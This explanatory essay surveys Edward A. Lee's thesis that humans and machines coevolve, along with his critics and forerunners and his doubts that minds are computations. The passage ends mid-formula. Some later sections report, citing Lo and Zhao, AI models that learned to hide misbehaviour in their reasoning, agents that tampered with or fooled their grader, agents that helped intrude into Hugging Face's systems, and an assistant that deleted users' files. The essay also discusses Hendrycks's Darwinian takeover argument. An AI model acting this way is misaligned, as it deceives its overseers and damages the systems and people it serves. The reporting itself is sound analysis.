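# Edward A. Lee's talks and interviews on the coevolution of humans and machines

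## Where Lee has set out these views, and how Lee says technology evolves

Edward Ashford Lee (born 1957) is an American computer scientist and electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2017 he has argued in lectures, podcasts and interviews that people and digital technology coevolve, meaning that each shapes how the other changes, and that people control the direction of technology less than they think. He specializes in embedded and cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, as in a car or a robot. He wrote his first embedded software in the 1970s, worked at Bell Labs from 1979 to 1982, joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986 and gave up teaching in 2018 to research and write. He makes the argument about coevolution in two books for general readers, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) and *The Coevolution* (2020), and most of the talks and interviews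 accompanied one or the other.

### The talks and interviews

Coevolution was part of Lee's argument from the start. Second Home's *Plato & The Nerd* (2017), which announced a London discussion on 6 October 2017, already says Lee believes technology is "co-evolving with humans". Lee spoke that same month with Luke Robert Mason, host of the event series Virtual Futures, and in December with Moira Gunn on the radio programme TechNation. On 29 August 2019 he talked with the futurist Nicole Sallak Anderson before a San Francisco audience, and the conversation is available as a podcast episode, CIIS's *The Co-Evolution of AI and Humans*.

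Lee discussed his second book in several places in 2020. In April he summarised its thesis in a blog post for embedded-systems engineers and talked to the credit-data company Experian for its DataTalk series, in *The Entwined Futures of Humans & Machines w/ Dr. Edward Lee*. Rorotoko published *The Coevolution*, the first part of Lee's own three-part introduction to the book, on 20 May. Mason interviewed him again that year for FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, which has a full transcript and is therefore the best record of how Lee argues in an interview. Two later conversations, New Books Network's *Edward Ashford Lee, "The Coevolution"* with John Traphagan and Singularity Radio's *How Humans and Machines Co-Evolve* (2023), are recordings with a short printed description.

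Vienna is the other main venue, because Lee helped to start digital humanism, a movement centred there that wants human interests and values to guide digital technology. He gave his first lecture in TU Wien's DigHum Lecture Series on 18 December 2019, according to TU Wien's *3rd talk of the DigHum Lecture Series* (2019), and an abstract survives. His lecture of 24 May 2022 exists on video and in a written report, Aichinger-Fankhauser (2022), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. Lee's own slides exist for two further talks: Lee (2022), in *Are We In Control?*, from a summer school that September, and Lee (2023), in *Rational Machines?*, from a conference on 16 November 2023. A Viennese publisher also published the book's last two chapters in German, as Lee (2023), in *Co-Evolution*. Lee returned in May 2025 for a panel on AI's technical direction, but the organisers' two-sentence recap on social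 media, by the Digital Humanism Conference (2025), attributes no view to any speaker.

*Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee*, by Lee and Barbara Steffen, appeared in 2025, but Steffen recorded the interview in 2023 at AISoLA, a computer science conference. The text was revised afterwards, since it cites a February 2024 newspaper article, and Lee remarks in it that an AI has edited the interview. It is evidence of his views in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, not of his views in 2025.

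Lamarr Institute's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Edward A. Lee on "Is Information Digital?"* (2026) announces a talk at TU Dortmund on 5 March, and AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) has an abstract with the same title. Both concern whether digital data can capture physical reality, and neither mentions coevolution. Embedded Systems Week's *Panels*, an undated programme, lists Lee on a panel about teaching and research in the age of AI. The most recent dated statement of the evolutionary argument in this group is therefore Lee's textbook chapter *Are We In Control?* (2024), which shares its title with the 2022 slides.

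### Copying, tools and selection

Lee opposes what he calls digital creationism, the belief that software is the product of deliberate top-down design. In the second Rorotoko piece, on *The Coevolution*, Lee (2020) defines it strictly, as the view that every aspect of a technology must come from a conscious decision by a human creator. He says he held something like this view for most of his career, and he compares it to the pride of a shopper who has brought home a bag of groceries, when farms, roads, lorries, shops and a payment system did nearly all the work.

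His alternative begins with copying. Lee told the FUTURES Podcast that nobody writes a program from scratch; even beginners in a first course get some code to start from. Programmers take fragments from GitHub, where developers publish code, and from Stack Overflow, where they answer one another's questions. They also use the libraries that come with a programming language, and join all these pieces with a fairly small amount of their own code. Lee calls the reusable pieces the codeome, by analogy with the genome. In his view, a new program is a mutation of older ones, and the mutation happens in the programmer.

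Languages, compilers and development environments also shape what programmers think of doing, so programmers do not choose freely. Lee believes these tools steered his own decisions for decades without his noticing. In 2020 he said he was orders of magnitude more productive than ten years before, and he credited the tools. When people worry that machines will learn to program themselves, he answers that machines already teach humans to program. His 2022 slides list some of these teachers: the code editors Eclipse and VS Code, the notebook software Jupyter, GitHub, Stack Overflow and Google.

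Most programs die out, and most of the code Lee has written sits in backup storage and will never run again. A few programs spread. Some of these enter the libraries that other programmers draw on, and some become part of the tools used to write new software. The surviving programs thus provide material for later programs and shape the habits of the people who write them. Lee gives Facebook as an example. Thousands of programs did very similar things and most went extinct, and he thinks it is a mistake to explain Facebook's survival by one brilliant founder. In the Rorotoko introduction, he adds that success depends less on technical excellence than on a program's ability to "go viral". On this account, addictive social media are also a product of selection.

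Lee sums up the process with an image from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every fishing boat in Brittany is a copy of another boat, and that a bad one sinks before anybody can copy it, so in this sense the sea fashions the boats. In Lee's 2022 version, users are the sea in which technology sails, but technology also shapes the sea. Companies are part of this loop too, because a company's software lasts only if the company does, and the company lasts only if its software does.

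Lee's account has all the ingredients of a Darwinian explanation: variation, inheritance and unequal survival. It is less clear how much room the explanation leaves for design, because Lee states it at different strengths. The April 2020 blog post *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines* (Lee, 2020) gives natural selection at least as big a role as top-down design. A few weeks later, for Rorotoko, he wrote that the cultural and technical context affects the outcome more than all the deliberate decisions of software engineers together. In his 2024 chapter, he writes that a chaotic evolutionary process "plays a major role". Hardly anyone would dispute this last claim, and it is enough to refute the strict form of digital creationism, which few working engineers can ever have believed. Supporting the stronger versions would require some way of weighing selection against deliberate decisions,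 and Lee does not offer one in these pieces. His grocery comparison gives them little support. Other people designed the lorries, the roads and the payment system, so the comparison supports the conclusion that design is spread over many people, which is a weaker claim than that selection produced the result.

The human role in Lee's account has also changed since 2020, when Lee described humans as the source of mutation and wrote that machines and software reproduce "mostly with our help, for now". By November 2023 Lee listed computer programming among the abilities that had emerged from large language models, systems trained to predict the next fragment of a text. In the AISoLA programme for 2026, the computer scientist David Dill describes coding as a task that AI agents excel at. These systems learn from existing code and recombine it, so Lee's mechanism fits them at least as well as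 it fits people. But humans now contribute a smaller share of the mutation, and the reply that machines teach humans to program no longer resolves the worry it was meant to address.

### The biological parallels

Lee says he was slow to accept an evolutionary view of software because of how he pictured evolution. He had imagined that a stray particle or a chemical alters DNA at random, and that the change usually kills the organism but occasionally benefits it. Programming looks nothing like that process. Reading about other sources of variation persuaded him.

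Lee compares the evolution of technology to gene transfer between microbes, in which, for example, a virus splices DNA from one bacterium into another. He finds this "quite analogous" to a programmer copying a routine from one program into another, and his 2022 slides coin the term "horizontal code transfer", after biology's "horizontal gene transfer". Lee also discusses endosymbiosis, the theory that plant and animal cells acquired some of their internal parts when one microbe swallowed another and made use of it instead of digesting it. The biologist Lynn Margulis did much to make the theory respectable. Lee gives no exact software counterpart for endosymbiosis, but his slides present it alongside the question of whether people are becoming cyborgs.

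He also made a stronger claim about biology on the FUTURES Podcast, where he said that biologists have found random mutation unable to account for evolution in the wild, and that antibiotic resistance in bacteria evolves much too fast for it. He cited no study, and the claim conflates how resistance spreads with how it originates. Gene transfer moves a gene that another microbe already has, so it can explain why resistance spreads quickly but not where the gene came from. The gene may well have arisen by random mutation. Lee is more careful in writing. In the last Rorotoko piece, on *The Coevolution*, he says only that the sources of mutation are much more complex than Darwin envisioned, which is enough for his comparison with software.

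Still, a virus does not look for the gene that a bacterium lacks, whereas a programmer on Stack Overflow is looking for exactly the missing piece and will usually test it before releasing anything. Lee comes close to granting this when he says that the newer biological mechanisms "almost start to look like agency". That makes the programmer a better fit for the theory, but it also reintroduces purpose. The more purposeful the mutations are, the closer the theory comes to the design it was supposed to replace.

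### Wikipedia as a living digital being

If software evolves, it might also be alive in some sense. Lee took this idea from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who calls the whole of technology the "technium" and describes it as a seventh kingdom of life. Lee thought Kelly's category was too broad, since it includes musical instruments. Lee holds that life is a process, never a static object, and that a running program is purely a process. He called such systems "living digital beings" and used the phrase as the book's working title until the publisher objected that it sounded silly.

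Lee's favourite example is Wikipedia, to whose foundation he has pledged the book's royalties. It began on a single server in 2001 and has been responding to requests ever since. None of the original servers is left, but Wikipedia continues on hundreds of others, much as a person continues while the body replaces its cells. Lee therefore considers the living thing to be the process, not the hardware. Its descendants are the many other wikis around the world, which inherit traits as pieces of codeome. It also has homeostasis, the ability of an organism to keep its internal conditions stable, because computers control the air conditioning in the server rooms.

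Some of these likenesses are stronger than others. Continuity through a complete change of parts is a real and interesting resemblance. Reproduction is a looser one, because people set up every one of those wikis. Lee accepts this and describes humans as the midwives of software. The air conditioning is the weakest, because a refrigerated warehouse also regulates its temperature.

"You don't want to push this analogy too far," Lee told Mason, calling it a metaphor for getting people to see technology as something they live among rather than as a set of passive tools. He wrote for Rorotoko that calling machines living does not mean assigning them rights or agency. He also notes that software, unlike any organism, can be copied perfectly and can travel at the speed of light. In the second chapter of his book, Lee collects ways in which digital technology resembles living things. In the seventh,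 he argues that machines will never resemble people because they are made of the wrong stuff. He cheerfully points out that the two chapters conflict.

By 2022 Lee had become somewhat less cautious. On the closing slide of a summer school lecture that year, Lee lists three kinds of evolution: biological evolution in genes, cultural evolution in memes (ideas and habits that people copy from each other) and technological evolution in code. Lee writes that the third differs from the others because the machines are developing "an autonomous agency" and a form of autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for the way a living system keeps producing and maintaining itself. Two years earlier Lee had said that machines use people, but "not yet" with any agency or deliberate decision. The slides give no example of a system that had acquired agency in the meantime.

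### How tools change the people who use them

Coevolution requires people and software to influence each other, and so far most of the influence has run from people to software. To explain how software influences people, Lee relies on the idea of an intellectual prosthesis, a tool that lets people do thinking they could not do unaided.

Lee illustrates this idea with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman. A historian of science found Feynman's handwritten notes on quantum electrodynamics and called them a record of his thinking. Feynman disagreed, saying that the notes were the thinking, which had happened in his head and on the paper together. Lee reasons that a search engine does far more than pencil and paper, because it connects pieces of information in a way no brain could, and because seeing two items together near the top of a search can change what they mean to the reader. He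 told the FUTURES Podcast that he could not have written *The Coevolution* without Google and Wikipedia.

Lee uses the Sumerian clay tablets to make the same point about a whole society. When scholars deciphered the tablets, which are more than 4,000 years old, they were disappointed to find mostly bureaucratic records. Lee thinks these dull records are instructive because people are bad at remembering numbers and transactions, and writing them down allowed a kind of society that could not have existed otherwise.

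Lee brought up the tablets after Mason mentioned the book's claim that human brains are shrinking. Lee said the brain is about 10 per cent smaller than it was 10,000 years ago, and suggested one explanation is that external aids have taken over work the brain does badly. This is his only example of inherited change in human bodies, and it is the weakest of his examples. He cites no source for the figure in the interview, much else in human life changed over the same period, and nearly all of that period passed before digital technology existed. Feynman's notes and the clay tablets are better evidence, but of people learning and institutions changing within a culture. The human half of Lee's coevolution is therefore mostly cultural. This fits his remark that the pandemic was turning people into "digital humans" within months, which is too fast for genetic change. He compared this rapid change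 to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change in short episodes separated by long periods of stability.

### Forerunners

Lee does not claim to have originated the thesis. He says it first occurred to him when he read *Turing's Cathedral* by George Dyson. Dyson had toured a Google data centre, which struck him as a living thing that took care of the people tending it.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea to the English writer Samuel Butler, who read Darwin's *Origin of Species* in New Zealand and in 1863 published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler suggested that humans were creating their own successors. He expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. In a second letter, in 1865, he described machines as extensions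 of the human body that increase mental and physical powers and change the surroundings in which people grow up, which is very close to Lee's idea of prostheses. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), humans and machines evolve together under market pressure. The novel also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because they need human help, by pointing out that flowers need bees. By 1933 the idea had reached American pulp fiction, where a robot in a story by Laurence Manning is amused that humans believe they are in charge: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

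One of Lee's favourite lines may also come from Butler. TU Wien Informatics' *9th International Conference on C&T* (2019), which despite its title is the abstract of Lee's December lecture, credits Richard Dawkins with the saying that a chicken is an egg's way of making another egg, then asks whether a human is a computer's way of making another computer. The 2022 slides and the New Books Network summary also credit Dawkins. Many writers attribute the saying to Butler's *Life and Habit* (1878), published decades before Dawkins was born.

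Butler became more pessimistic than Lee. In *Erewhon* the machines prey on people's preference for material over spiritual interests, and Taylor and Dorin quote Butler's fear that the human body might become "purely rudimentary" once machines did the work. Lee's account of the shrinking brain is much like this, except that he thinks people have become smarter, at least collectively.

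## Why Lee expects symbiosis rather than a machine takeover

Lee starts from much the same evolutionary picture as Butler but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The abstract of his December 2019 Vienna lecture, published by TU Wien Informatics, calls a continuing symbiosis of culture and technology more likely than "a planetary wipe-out of humanity". He explained his reasons most fully a few months later in an interview with Luke Robert Mason for the FUTURES Podcast.

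### The argument of 2020

Lee did not number his steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. People and machines depend on each other. Switching off every computer would cause mass starvation, and machines would not progress very rapidly if people stopped working on them.
2. When one partner is extremely destructive to another that it depends on, both are likely to die out, or at least one of them.
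3. People react to harmful software much as a body reacts to an infection, by suppressing it.
4. Selection is therefore more likely to strengthen the partnership than the competition.

Lee compared the present relationship between people and computers to the one between people and their gut microbes. He said that a single human being is far more complex than all the computers on the planet together, so the partners are at least as unequal as a person and their gut bacteria. People nevertheless depend on those bacteria, and an overdose of antibiotics can kill enough of them to make a person dangerously ill. According to Lee, the microbes also influence their host by making proteins that release hormones, which make the host crave foods that suit the microbes. This trait persists without any planning because it benefits the microbes and does the host little harm. Lee thought Twitter worked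 similarly. It was making Donald Trump angry enough to demand executive orders against social media companies, and those orders could change Twitter in turn.

If machines are like gut microbes, the harm they do is like an illness. Lee calls such harms pathologies, and he complains that "doomsday books" treat them as a war with an alien species. People try to defeat or keep out an invader that does not need them, but a patient with a gut infection has to go on living with gut bacteria and wants treatment that restores the balance. Lee's example is WannaCry, a program that spread in 2017, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. People responded by giving their machines what Lee calls antibodies against it. He expects more pathologies to appear and people to fight them too.

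Lee opens his chapter on pathologies with a 1951 BBC radio lecture in which Alan Turing argued that machines could closely simulate the human mind. Turing predicted that they would eventually take control, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. Mason asked Lee about people who now say that AI will realise it doesn't need us around. Lee replied with the points about dependence and infection, and said they made him relatively optimistic. Earlier in the interview, he had called it "certainly a possibility" that machines would stop needing people, who would then become the parasites. He said that evolution is hard to predict, but thought this outcome "pretty unlikely".

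### Mutual dependence and machines that write code

The mathematician David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, considers mutual dependence Lee's fundamental point. He writes that people would be back in the Dark Ages if machines suddenly disappeared, and calls this an obligate symbiosis, like the one between cows and the bacteria that digest cellulose for them. Strictly speaking, the symbiosis is not obligate for humans, because people survived the Dark Ages. The sociologist Tanja Kubes (2024) is more exact in *Homo ex machina*, a review of the German edition for the website Soziopolis. She says the human species could still survive without its machines, though she does not claim that most individuals would.

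In 2020, machines depended on people much more than people depended on machines, but Lee did not claim this was permanent. He told Mason that machines were very dependent on people "right now". In an introduction to his book that May, Lee asked whether digital artifacts could reproduce "on their own, without the help of humans", a question on which his forecast of symbiosis depends heavily. He called the question hard and said the book had no easy answer to it.

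Mumford accepts Lee's account of coevolution but worries about this point. He applies the account to OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to all of a user's devices, which sometimes deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone. Cautious users now run it on a separate laptop, and Mumford expects this "mutation" to go extinct. So far this fits Lee's prediction that pathologies would be suppressed. But AIs have become so good at coding that Mumford thinks they will probably join human programmers in writing their own updates. He calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist Lamarck, who believed that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. Mumford sees "nightmare possibilities" in this, because an AI that improved itself could pass on the improvement directly.

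Lee had answered this worry in advance by saying that machines already teach humans to program. His answer counts against a single moment when machines take over the writing of software, because people and tools have long written it together, but it does not show that machines will keep needing people. An AI that writes the code itself does not need a programmer the way a teaching tool does. Research is also shifting toward AI that does the work itself. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that in September 2026 it ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Nobody could supervise each step of work on that scale.

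People still build the chips and power stations, pay for the computing and decide which systems to run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this division of labour. Programs determine what their descendants are like, while people control the fitness function, the measure of success that governs which programs spread. Lee's claim of mutual dependence therefore still holds in 2026, but on narrower grounds than he gave, because people are becoming less necessary for writing software, though they are still needed to supply its resources and judge it.

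### Whether harmful partners become milder

Lee used the pandemic to illustrate the claim that destructive partners die out. He said some earlier viruses killed their hosts quickly, whereas the coronavirus killed a smaller share of its hosts, which helped it spread. Biologists once made this idea a general law, the avirulence hypothesis, usually credited to Theobald Smith. It holds that pathogens gain nothing by harming their hosts and should evolve until they are harmless.

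Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, explain what is wrong with it. In a standard model of epidemics, the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect is proportional to

β / (γ + δ)

where β is the rate of transmission, γ the rate of recovery and δ the extra death rate that the infection causes. If these three quantities are independent, a lower δ always means more infections, and the pathogen evolves towards harmlessness. Roy Anderson and Robert May objected that they are not independent. A pathogen that makes more copies of itself tends to spread more easily and also to do more damage. If each further bit of damage brings a smaller gain in transmission, the pathogen does best at an intermediate level of harm. One that starts below this level will become more dangerous.

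The historical record is mixed. The myxoma virus, which Australia used against its rabbits, at first became less lethal, but later strains were better at suppressing the rabbits' immune systems. HIV became less virulent in Uganda, did not change in Switzerland and became more virulent in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. COVID-19 is a poor example for Lee, because death from it does not shorten the time a patient is infectious, and the virus can also live in other species. Kun and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict whether COVID-19 will become milder.

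Both theories imply that a pathogen will not evolve to kill every host, which gives Lee some support against the prospect of human extinction. They give him much less support against the prospect of serious and lasting harm. Applied to software, the trade-off predicts products that harm their users to whatever degree best helps the products spread. This fits Lee's explanation of addictive social media better than it fits his optimism. The argument against extinction also assumes that a pathogen loses something when its host dies. A virus with another host species loses less, as would machines that could maintain themselves.

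### People as the immune system and as the source of harm

WannaCry is a favourable case for the comparison with an immune response because the damage was sudden and obvious, and its victims had no reason to tolerate it. People are slower to act against harms that build up gradually or give pleasure. Lee counts the effects of social media as an illness, yet he also says that addictive software wins because it is addictive, so in that case selection made the illness worse.

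Lee told Barbara Steffen in an interview that he was worried about another slow harm, the growing number of sham academic papers written largely by AIs. If developers train the next AIs on these papers, the errors feed back and could produce systems whose knowledge is "largely fabricated". If society meanwhile gives machines more trust and responsibility, he said, "we could end up in a very bad place". In 2020 Lee had relied on feedback to suppress pathologies, but in this example feedback makes the pathology worse. His language about remedies had also shifted from forecast to advice. He had told Mason that suppression was "a natural thing that's going to happen", but he told Steffen that society would have to be proactive about curbing harmful uses and, in some cases, correct its course after bad things had happened.

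A defence can also make matters worse. Kun and colleagues describe a vaccine against Marek's disease, a viral infection of poultry, that prevented symptoms but not transmission. Strains that would have killed an unvaccinated bird too quickly to spread could now circulate. Lo and Zhao report a comparable effect in AI. When developers penalised models heavily for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, the models learned to conceal it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Unlike WannaCry, these agents could study the defences against them. About 700 of them also helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

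Lee thinks the greater danger comes from people. He told Mason that humans are "the scarier part" of the partnership with machines, because they deliberately develop technology to destroy one another. He thought this far more likely to be really destructive than AIs that learn to program themselves and discover that they no longer need anybody. He repeated the view to Steffen after ChatGPT appeared, saying that people have "a rather grim track record" of using technology against each other and would find creative ways to do so with AI. WannaCry is consistent with his view, since people wrote it to extort money. But the two dangers can occur together, and the Hugging Face intrusion is not clearly one or the other. People built the agents and set them to work, yet Lo and Zhao cite the episode as a case of AI evading human control. Lee's view also creates a difficulty for his argument, because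 the humans he considers more dangerous are also responsible for the immune response.

### Darwinian arguments for a takeover

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety shares Lee's belief that selection will shape technology but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AIs meet every condition for natural selection. Competition makes the selection harsh, because companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI with fewer checks will beat their rivals. Selection also favours what he calls selfish behaviour, which spreads an agent at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to perform better.

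Hendrycks expects mutual benefit between humans and AIs to be temporary, because reciprocity makes sense only while people have something to offer. Humans often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and he argues that AIs far more capable than humans would have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have with them. He and Lee agree that the partnership depends on mutual benefit but disagree about how long it will last.

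Hendrycks and Lee also interpret people's dependence on machines differently. Lee regards the disaster that would follow from shutting down all computers as evidence of symbiosis. Hendrycks observes that an AI built into daily operations is harder to switch off than a separate one, and so more likely to survive. On his account, selection may produce this dependence because it stops people from removing a harmful system. That is a serious problem for Lee's forecast, which requires that people depend on machines and can still suppress the bad ones.

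Hendrycks's argument has a weakness too, because he treats selection among AIs as if it happened in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose traits such as docility, and doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish machines. Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which grants that Darwinian selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in computers as well as in nature.

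Lee cannot easily use this reply, because it relies on people choosing with foresight, and he argues against digital creationism that deliberate choices matter less than engineers suppose. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Domestication is a breeder scenario, while Lee's picture of technology is much closer to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors find the ecosystem prospect alarming. They want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

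Lo and Zhao come closest to a formal test of Lee's argument. They begin with Butler's suggestion that machines will treat people kindly because they depend on them, and ask when selection would actually favour this. In their model, families of AI systems compete. Each system either puts all its resources into copying itself or gives up a fraction *c* of them to do something useful for people. In each generation there is a probability *p* that a failure hits a whole family at once, after which its members need restoring. People restore a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The systems also have some capacity to restore themselves, and *a* is the ratio of this capacity to the human one. If people offer repairs and no other reward, and *s* is above one half, selection favours the following share of helpful behaviour:

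p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

A negative result counts as zero and a result above one counts as one. Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses a tenth of a system's resources. If people judge perfectly and the AIs cannot repair themselves, the share is 20 per cent. It falls to zero once the AIs' capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of the human capacity. Even for wholly dependent AIs, it is zero unless *s* is above roughly 0.86. If people restore helpful and unhelpful systems alike, selection favours giving no help, because unhelpful systems benefit from a thriving human population without spending resources on helping.

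In Lo and Zhao's model, mutual dependence alone does not make machines good partners. Lee's argument therefore has to rely mostly on the immune response, which here means people's ability to tell helpful systems from harmful ones and treat them differently. Lo and Zhao also show how that ability could decay. Judging AIs takes effort but everyone shares the benefit, so individuals have a reason to leave it to others. One result does favour Lee. Under the model's assumptions, AIs that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, because human decline weakens them as well. Lo and Zhao assume the size of the harms and benefits rather than measuring them, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

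*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely selection can follow whatever people pay for. The experiment gave populations of 20 AI agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions the model wrote by revising those of a profitable survivor. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In another, they paid for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote and nothing for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Nobody told the agents the rules or gave them any feedback, so they could not have been scheming. The second market was artificial because it paid for every answer, right or wrong, and real customers would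 presumably complain. Lee's forecast depends on such a response, because selection strengthens the partnership only where people notice the harm and stop paying for it.

### What a lasting symbiosis could be like

A symbiosis could also last without leaving people in charge. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes an argument by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. Lee uses the same merger as a model for technology. Many of life's great transitions also "involved a loss of autonomy", according to a press statement about the argument on the German science news service idw. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from one of those microbes. They have lasted more than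 a billion years but can no longer live on their own. The history of the cell suggests that the smaller partner can undergo both symbiosis and takeover, which Lee contrasts with each other.

Kubes's review is favourable overall, but she objects that Lee does not explain how people could reduce the dangers he describes, only that clinging to digital creationism will fail. She also regrets that Lee, in the full English book as well as the two translated chapters, ignores nearly all the scholarship on how humans and non-humans shape each other, including the work of Donna Haraway, Bruno Latour and Katherine Hayles.

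Kubes also notices that Lee writes of software that ages, dies and gets killed, and she concludes that he does not mean the biology as a metaphor. Lee had told Mason, however, that living digital beings were a metaphor. A metaphor can suggest new ways of looking at technology, but it cannot show that selection will favour people. Lee's forecast depends on that selection being real and working in people's favour. Even then, Kubes finds little reassurance. In her summary of Lee's argument, rapid coevolution may be useful to the species and still often end in death for the individual.

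## Whether minds are computations, and whether machines can be held responsible

Lee describes machines as partners of people rather than as people in the making. In the 2020 interview for the FUTURES Podcast, Luke Robert Mason raised the idea that consciousness might emerge once enough silicon and networks came together. Lee answered that many people, especially computer scientists, take for granted that human thought is fundamentally a computation. He calls this belief dataism, a term from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, and considers it a faith with "rather weak evidence".

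### What a universal Turing machine can imitate

Lee is willing to assume that the brain is a machine, but not that it is a computing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols one step at a time according to fixed rules. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single "universal" machine of this kind can imitate all the others. Lee says many of his colleagues take this to mean that a computer can imitate any machine. He is right that Turing did not prove this. Whether a computer could simulate every physical process, including a brain, is a separate question about physics.

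Lee told Mason that Turing machines proceed in discrete steps, work on digital data and eventually stop. People share only the last property, he joked, since "we all terminate". Under the standard definition, however, a Turing machine can run for ever. The halting problem, the question of whether a given machine will ever stop, arises only because some never do. Lee's description fits the narrower idea of an algorithm that finishes and gives an answer. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (Lee, 2022) explicitly adopts this narrower meaning and adds the condition that the machine has all its inputs at the start, so nothing it does can affect what it learns next.

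He illustrates the condition with cruise control, which measures the car's speed, opens the throttle a little if the car is too slow, closes it a little if the car is too fast, and repeats. To do this job as a computation in Lee's sense, a machine would have to work out every throttle setting before the car left. A two-hour trip with ten settings a second needs 72,000 of them, and the calculation would have to account for every hill, the weight of every passenger and the response of the engine. The version with feedback is simple enough that engineers could have built it with 1930s technology.

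The example shows how much a machine gains from feedback, but it does not distinguish minds from computers, because a digital computer can run cruise control. Lee accepts that his definition leaves out "many of the processes we accomplish today using digital computers". In the interview he had argued that even if the brain is a machine, a computer might be unable to replicate it, because computers "are all Turing machines". By his 2022 definition, a computer connected to a car or to the internet does more than a Turing machine, so that argument no longer applies to it. That leaves only discrete steps and discrete data to distinguish computers from brains.

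### Neurons, timing and bodies

Lee traces dataism to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in the 1940s described neurons as simple logical switches, and to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that the same mental processes could run on different materials. If neurons only carry out logic, silicon that carries out the same logic should think the same thoughts. Lee objects that this ignores the timing of neurons' firing, which neuroscientists know to be extremely important. His objection is good against the picture of neurons as switches but weaker against computer models in general, because a program can keep track of firing times too.

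Lee's 2022 paper raises a deeper objection, that many physical processes vary continuously and some are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome. A computer has to round its numbers, so its simulation of a chaotic process eventually diverges from the real one, as weather forecasts do. But a simulated storm that arrives on the wrong day still behaves like a storm. Random disturbances would also keep a brain from following exactly the same path twice, even if it could be restarted from the same state. *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* goes further and argues that perfect analogue networks could in theory compute things that no ordinary computer can, but that noise, which is everywhere in biology, removes this advantage.

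None of this proves that the brain computes. In The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a philosopher agrees with Lee that there is no evidence of computation in neural systems, but accepts that computers can approximate some idealised mathematical models as closely as anyone likes. These views are compatible, since a computer can simulate a storm even though storms do not compute. Lee therefore has a stronger case against dataism as a description of the brain than against the possibility of building something that works like a brain.

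His other argument comes from psychology. Esther Thelen, a developmental psychologist, held that the mind is the interaction of the brain with the body and its surroundings, rather than something inside the brain that receives data and sends out commands. Lee calls this embodied cognition and finds support for it in robotics. Honda's Asimo robot used about sixteen times as much energy as a person to walk, because its motors forced every joint to a precise angle. People rely on gravity and the swing of their limbs for much of the motion, and engineers have built legs that walk down a slope with no motor or electronics. Another robot started with no information about how many limbs it had. It made random movements, used the results to build a model of its body, and learned a new gait after losing part of a leg.

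These robots show that a body can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. Lee went further in 2020, telling Mason that machines would become "less digital and less algorithmic" as they interacted more with the physical world. That does not follow, because a robot that learns its own gait may still run on a digital computer. Lee concedes in the 2022 paper that, with good enough models, a conventional computation could solve the cruise control and robotics problems at least approximately.

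### Mind uploading and Shannon's theorem

If a mind were digital information, people might one day copy it into a computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways of doing this: replacing parts of the brain gradually, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Lee's argument against uploading relies on a theorem by Claude Shannon about communication. Lee told Mason it came from the 1950s, but Shannon published it in 1948, as Lloyd, in *From the Analog to the Digital*, records. For a channel with a common type of random noise, the theorem gives

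C = B log2(1 + S/N)

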